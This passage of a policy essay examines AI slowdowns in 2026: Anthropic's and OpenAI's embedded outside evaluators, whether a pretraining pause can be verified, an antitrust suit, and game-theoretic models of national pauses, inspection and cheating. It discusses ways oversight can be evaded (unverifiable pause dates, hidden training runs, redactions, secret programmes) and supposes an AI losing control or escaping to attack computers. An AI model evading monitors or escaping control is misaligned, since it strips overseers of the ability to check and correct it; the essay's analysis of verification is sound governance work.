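The embedded evaluators are a better test of the theory, because Anthropic made a specific promise and a rival publicly promised to match it. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

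| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; two other organizations with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly that of its own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Different terms for each; Apollo has six people for four months |
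| Publication | No veto over METR's findings; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The details on Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and most of those on OpenAI come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic came fairly close to keeping its promise, at least with METR. Before the announcement, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

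OpenAI has done less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak with, and that it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said the arrangement contradicted Altman's pledge, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. The article also reports that OpenAI told NPR that the industry had no established standards for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak with other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

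OpenAI probably did follow Anthropic, but it did less, as followers in the laboratory experiments also tended to do. Altman responded within hours and took up the specific idea of employee-level access, which suggests imitation more than a separate plan. But the Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI its own reason to invite outsiders in, and OpenAI presented the November programme as fulfilling a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in late September.

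Even with full access, the evaluators would have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem during their six days at OpenAI. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one investigator described as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

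### Did Google gain from Anthropic's delay?

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back. Neon ranked third on a widely used index of AI models, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The dates fit poorly with the claim that Google took advantage of Anthropic's restraint.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 October | Google introduces Argon, an earlier Gemini 4 model |
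| 26 October | Anthropic's public prospectus discloses a delay in pretraining |
| 9 November | Anthropic announces Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay describes the delay until January |

Neon came out twelve days before the essay, so the essay cannot have prompted it. Google could have read about the delay in the prospectus 23 days before Neon's release, which is enough time to change a price or a launch date but hardly enough to develop a frontier model. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, so Google was already releasing models quickly before Anthropic disclosed anything. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, described Neon's improvement over Google's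 previous model as small.

The timing of the delayed model is a bigger problem for the claim. Even if Anthropic had begun pretraining in November as planned, it would have needed months to finish and test the model, so customers who chose Neon that month could not have chosen the delayed model instead. Any gain for Google from the pretraining delay should appear in 2027.

Google could have gained sooner from the finished models that Anthropic withheld. If Anthropic would otherwise have been selling one of them in November, and it was better than Neon, some customers probably went to Google because they couldn't buy it. Amodei's announcement is not enough to establish whether this happened, and Anthropic did have new models on the market that month.

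Google's growth over the autumn wouldn't show how Anthropic's delay affected Google either. Anthropic's quarterly growth had already fallen from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, before it disclosed any delay. Mowshowitz attributes the fall to unpopular models, customers' objections to how Anthropic retained their data, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. A customer who left Anthropic in September for one of these reasons would look the same in Google's accounts as one who left in November because of the delay. Better evidence would be Google expanding a training run beyond its plans after 26 October, or large customers naming the missing model as their reason for switching.

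### Can outsiders check a pause?

A delay in pretraining is harder to verify than a decision to hold back a finished model, because pretraining happens inside data centres, while anyone can see that a model is not on sale. Only Anthropic knew how firm its November starting date was. A company could announce a date it never expected to meet and then take credit for the delay. It could also pause one large run but continue smaller experiments, whose improvements would later make up the lost time.

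The second problem affects Anthropic's delay, because the company kept its smaller projects going. METR found that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on data from mid-August to late October, when Amodei was already calling for a slower pace. This shows that a company can slow one stage of its work while its research as a whole is still accelerating. It doesn't show that the delay is false, since pretraining was only due to start in November.

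Outsiders have two reasons to put some trust in what Anthropic says. Anthropic put the earlier account of the delay in a prospectus, and a company that misleads investors there risks being sued. METR's staff also now work inside the company, where they would have a fair chance of noticing a large training run. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any such promise verifiable. But Anthropic can still redact what they publish, and its redactions limited how precisely METR could report on the speed of Anthropic's research.

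### Do the leading companies benefit?

Some critics see the warnings as advertising. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of them might be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable, and Nolan suggested in April that withholding Mythos could benefit Anthropic in the long run. Strict safety rules could also protect the leading companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford audits and secure data centres.

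This objection is stronger against a rule for the whole industry than against a company that slows down alone. A company trying to entrench itself would do better to ask for rules and keep training until they took effect, since slowing down alone lets rivals catch up. Freely downloadable models trail the leading commercial ones by only about four months, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and a six-week delay gives up more than a third of that lead. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, Yeni Şafak reports.

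However, Anthropic is also asking for rules, and it has told investors it intends to keep up. In an earlier draft of its prospectus, it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the public version as meaning that Anthropic would do little on its own to control the pace of frontier development beyond admitting evaluators. By the end of November, it had gone somewhat further. Its shares were worth about $1.3 trillion by then, down from $2 trillion on their first day, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. AI shares in general were falling, so the drop is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

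### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. It also cites the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination, although the passage it quotes is about pressure *not* to slow down.

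The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, Huamani reports, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally allows companies to make the same choice independently, so the case may depend on whether the executives made a deal or only reacted in public to the same essay and the same summer of accidents. Telling these apart is much like telling imitation from a common shock.

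Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and, in his September essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both may be right, because a company can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but a shared limit on training is harder to defend legally.

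The threat of such suits discourages conditional commitments. If a company offers to pause as long as its competitors do, and they accept, the result looks much like an agreement to restrict output. *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed such a scheme. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop related research and notify the other developers, who would also stop until safeguards were in place. One version would be entirely voluntary and rely on public pressure. Anthropic's self-imposed, unconditional delay until January is much safer legally, but it leaves OpenAI and Google free to carry on.

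## Whether one country could slow AI and be followed

Unlike Anthropic, a government could order every AI company on its territory to slow down at the same time. The companies would not need an agreement among themselves, which a court might strike down, and customers could not escape the slowdown by switching to a domestic rival. But foreign companies could still carry on. For the United States, whose companies lead the field, the main question is what China would do.

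In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most deal with the bomb, arms control and international inspection, while those on nuclear power mainly concern safety rules. Countries that gave up nuclear power on their own are a closer match for a country that slows AI alone, but the two technologies differ in ways that affect what rivals would do.

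### How AI differs from nuclear power

| | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Chance that others follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from carrying on | Slightly cheaper or cleaner electricity, after years of building | Sales within months, and perhaps military power | Lower |
| Who suffers the harm | Mainly the country with the reactor and its neighbours | Everyone, if people lose control of a system | Higher, if rivals believe in the danger |
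| Visibility | Outsiders can tell whether a reactor is running | Outsiders can see a data centre but not what it computes | Lower |
| Capable actors | About 30 countries run reactors | A handful of companies, nearly all in two countries | Higher |
| Copying | Takes licences, training and years of practice | Methods spread within months, and a thief can copy a finished model | Could go either way |
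| Cost of resuming | Very high after a long gap | Low while the chips and staff remain | Could go either way |

The largest difference between AI and the earlier cases is how much a country would gain by carrying on. The United States gave up germ weapons it did not need and a plutonium industry that barely existed. A government that holds back frontier AI gives up something its companies could sell within months, and many officials believe that AI will decide the balance of power. However, a government could stop companies from training more capable models and still let everyone use the existing ones. That would be closer to what the United Arab Emirates did, giving up enrichment but keeping its reactors, than to Germany's closure of all its reactors.

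Germany removed most of the risk of an accident on its soil by closing its reactors, whatever France did. A country that stops developing AI is still exposed if a foreign company loses control of a system, so it has less reason to act alone. But if the first uncontrollable system would do most of the damage, a country gains little safety by stopping while its rival continues, and much more by stopping once the rival has stopped. Their choices are then strategic complements, whereas in Hoel's model of pollution they were substitutes.

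Because software is hard to monitor, many of the proposals Hatz reviewed would have inspectors track AI chips, much as they now track uranium. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Also, anyone who obtains a trained model's file can run it on other chips, and uranium has no equivalent.

Copying makes a lead hard to keep. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and expects the main ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate. But a rival that relies on copying has less to copy once the leader stops. When the United States gave up reprocessing, France was not held back in this way, because French engineers did not need American progress to build their plants.

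The American nuclear industry had to relearn how to build reactors after thirty years without new orders, while an AI company that stopped training for a year would still have its chips and probably most of its researchers. Because an AI pause would be easier to reverse, it is less risky to try but also less convincing to a rival, who knows that it could end next month.

### How long a leader could stop

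Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculated how long a leading country could stop before a follower caught up. The leader in the model has just built an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and, at full speed, would need another 18 months to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

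For example, suppose the follower is 6 points behind and gains 1 point a month, with 0.2 coming from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gains about 4 points in the first six months. The last 2 points take another six months because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. The leader can therefore stop for about twelve months before it loses its six-month lead.

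In this example, the leader's halt has negative leakage because the follower slows down too. This doesn't count as following, since the follower never decided to hold back.

The twelve months are an assumption, however. Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. The answer was 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research would then be worth only what the leader could achieve with 1.7 percent of its computing power, which seems low for China. Gan also tried followers that do more of their own research:

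| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader | Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's computing power | Months to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 |
| 61% | About 7% | 9.1 |
| 41% | About 18% | 7.6 |
| None | About 50% | 6.0 |
| None | 100% | 4.4 |

Gan also estimated the risk of a catastrophe, starting from another AI Futures Project assumption, that the risk is 75 percent if the leader develops AI at full speed. The risk rises to 80 percent if the follower races too. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone stops for twelve months and works on safety, and to 27 percent if both stop for that long, so the follower's participation makes little difference in the first year. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and after 24 months the risk falls to 7 percent.

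These figures hold only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by disabling it. Otherwise the follower completes its own system, with less knowledge of how to make it safe. The leader's solo pause then lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, and even a joint pause of 24 months leaves it at 79 percent. The case for stopping alone depends heavily on what the leader could do about its rival's AI afterwards.

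The effect of slowing down also depends on when it happens. Gan used a model to test a rule that slows a country's development just enough to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling. The rule cuts the risk from 75 to 65 percent for the leader on its own, but raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent when a follower is racing. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. A short pause at the beginning does much better in this model.

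### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

Gan then asked whether two countries would keep a secret programme going during a joint pause. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and nobody catches it in time, it gets 3.2 and the country that complied gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise alone will not make them comply.

Inspection can remove the incentive to cheat. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and each gets 1.0. When the chance of being caught reaches about 32 percent, the expected payoff from cheating falls to about 2.5 (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0). Cheating is then no longer worthwhile, even though about two out of three attempts would still succeed.

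A pause becomes harder to enforce over time because chips keep accumulating. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a secret programme that would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors would have less time to find it and would have to look harder, until the burden of inspection outweighed the agreement's benefits. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months, but the date depends heavily on the assumptions.

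| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in an open race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
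| Risks taken from Gan's own simulation | 10.4, and only from month 6.1 |
| The same, but with a 25% risk at full speed | 0.1 |

Gan says that the model's values for survival and for control of the technology are not based on evidence, so month 18.9 is not a sound basis for planning a treaty. The direction of the effects is more useful. For instance, if growing computing power shortens the time available to respond, an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer.

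Under the simulated risks, a country known to be too afraid to race has trouble holding its rival to an agreement to pause. At the start of the pause, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower therefore has no reason to fear a restart, and no amount of inspection deters it. The leader's threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made restarting safe enough.

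### When a state would pause out of self-interest

Gan assumes that each country would rather cheat than comply if it could get away with it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a loss of control would have to be for countries to stop preferring to cheat. In their model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states equally. A state that pauses has no risk of losing control of its own AI but is less likely to win.

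A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Two equal rivals that make the same choice each have a 50 percent chance of winning, while one that races against a paused rival has about 82 percent in the version with little technical uncertainty. Their formulas give the following payoffs to one state, depending on how costly a loss of control would be compared with the value of a safe win:

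| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause whatever the rival does |

With a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 4, it is a stag hunt, in which one state's example can persuade the other. The game becomes a stag hunt at a cost of about 1.6 and stops being one at about 8.9. With more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chances.

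A government that believed in a 15 percent chance of human extinction would presumably put the cost far above 8.9, but most governments behave as though they do not believe it. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Reducing the chance to 5 percent raises the cost at which a state will join a rival's pause to about 2.9, but lowers the cost at which it will pause alone to 5.2. In this model, a race that takes fewer risks also gains less speed, so a state that pauses alone gives up less.

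When one country is ahead, it can do best to pause even though its rival does best to race. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, and a loss of control carries a penalty of 2. The leader does best to pause even if the trailing country races, since the leader will probably still win. The trailing country does best to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

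The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Its "pause" is milder than a ban because a state that pauses can still win the race. A country that gave up the technology would therefore lose more than the paper's account of pausing suggests.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would move them towards the stag hunt. They cite opinion polls, open letters, the 2023 international declaration at Bletchley Park in England and President Biden's order on AI safety. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

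### Making restraint believable

In the stag hunt, a state holds back only if it believes that the other will. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a belief reasonable, but for a different kind of restraint. Patell and Guest want the country to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, even if it could, so that a frightened rival does not attack before the United States has that ability.

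A promise of this kind could also make a rival less afraid of losing, and so more willing to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model with equal rivals, if a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state will join a pause once the harm from losing control reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6, and will pause alone once it reaches 5.9 instead of 8.9.

Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The first is that AI might make the United States so powerful that costs which seem large today would no longer deter it. Breaking a promise might damage its reputation, for instance, but a dominant country might not care. The second is that its leaders could change, or the same leaders could become more aggressive as they gained power. Spending money up front to show good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive state would gladly pay if it could then take what it wanted.

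They suggest combining several measures, since none would be enough alone.

| Measure | What it would cost the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks and public promises | Little, apart from reputation if it breaks them | Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary |
| Respect for other states' sovereignty written into the rules AI systems are trained to follow | Research to make systems obey, and less freedom to use them | Developers cannot yet guarantee obedience or prove it to foreigners |
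| Chips with built-in limits on dangerous uses | Perhaps several years of development | An AI without obvious military skills could still help to invent weapons |
| Senior officials with a record of restraint | A narrower choice of people | Officials leave, and power may change those who stay |
| More oversight by Congress of secret weapons programmes, first strikes and covert action | Less secrecy and freedom for the president | Could suggest that new weapons are close; similar bills have failed |
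| Chips held in a foreign country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word | Control over valuable assets | The chips may be worth too little to deter, and a powerful state might take them back |

Keeping chips abroad is the most ambitious of these. The United States could still use them remotely for ordinary work, so it would lose nothing as long as it kept its promise. Patell and Guest admit that the United States seems very unlikely to agree to this today.

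A state could show that it was slowing its own AI development by leaving data centres idle. If foreigners could confirm they were idle, this would be fairly convincing evidence, because an aggressive state might spend money to hide its intentions but would need the months lost by slowing down to win a race. The government could also announce in advance what would make it resume, somewhat as the Emirates secured a right to reopen their agreement. Its rival would then know that continuing to race would end the pause.

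### What inspectors would have to check

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. In the scheme he describes, governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Each government would let the others check that it was complying.

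The ban has to apply to training because training is much easier to detect than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its file might be about a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive, so a country could never prove that it had deleted every copy. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because plutonium cannot be copied. An AI agreement would therefore be far harder to enforce if it were made after someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model than if it were made before.

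Better methods would gradually undermine the ban by reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs. According to the estimates Barnett cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, it would need about 1,100 in two years at the slower rate and about three at the faster rate. Inspectors might find a secret site with 1,100 chips, but they could hardly search every building for three. The scheme therefore also restricts research, which inspectors would check partly by interviewing researchers. Those interviews would achieve little if AI systems could do the research.

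A government can take some steps without a rival's consent. It can start recording where its own chips are and help keep chip production in a few factories while its companies continue to develop AI. Barnett thinks a government would give up relatively little by taking such steps now, and that they would make it possible to slow down later. They would also make an agreement with China easier to carry out if both governments later wanted one, but they would not persuade China to follow.

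### The argument about China

The usual objection to slowing down alone is that China would take the lead. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Roussel and colleagues, his evidence was that the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had just announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

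Alibaba made those plans while American companies were going at full speed. The plans suggest that Alibaba would carry on if the United States slowed down, but not that it would do more in response. This may not reassure American strategists much, since a country that stops still loses its lead to a rival that keeps going. The difference matters more for the total danger, because one country's restraint still reduces the amount of risky development if its rivals carry on as before, but might not if it makes them speed up.

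Gan's model gives some support to the view that the leader has room to slow. A follower that copies nothing and has about half the leader's computing power needs six months to make up a six-month lead, and one that relies heavily on copying needs longer. Only a follower with much more computing power than that would be faster, and one with as much as the leader would need 4.4 months. A government could gain more time by protecting its companies' secrets. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the longest possible pause from 12 months to about 15. But a leader that uses all of this time ends the pause level with its rival. The United States would have given up its lead to do safety research, which is reasonable only if the research works and the danger is real.

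Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether racing would make the United States more secure. It could lose the race. Fear that one side was about to gain a decisive advantage could also start a war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And whoever won might lose control of the AI. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke China into racing. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and with other countries.

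Writers disagree about how much the winner would gain. Some cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that a superintelligent AI could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would prevent this. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power would lose less by slowing down than its strategists fear, and China should be less afraid of an American lead for the same reason.

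A government that thinks AI is dangerous enough should slow down whatever China does, as in the last row of the table of payoffs. But it may then lose its influence over China's choice, because if China knows the United States will never resume, it can race without provoking the United States to do the same. The government can partly avoid this by slowing down now while keeping its chips and staff ready. The pause would then be less final, and so less reassuring, but China would have more reason to join it.

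### American and Chinese policy in late 2026

The United States has not tried to slow down. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities. The Trump administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Since October 2022 the government has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, changing the rules several times. These restrictions hold back a rival rather than American companies. In Gan's model they would let the United States stop for longer, though it has shown no sign of wanting to use them that way.

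Chinese policy has put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027. A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Both are consistent with Rendall and colleagues' view that Beijing is not yet committed to a race to superintelligence. But a government can pursue wide adoption and frontier research at once, and at least one large company, Alibaba, plans to do both.

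The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

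The incident channel could be useful if an AI escaped and attacked computers in the other country, since each government could tell the other that it had not ordered the attack. The channel does not limit what either country may develop. Neither country followed the other in wanting it, because the summer's accidents at American companies gave both the same reason. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Gorbachev answered a definite American withdrawal within eight days in 1991, but Washington has so far shown no comparable restraint in AI for Beijing to match.
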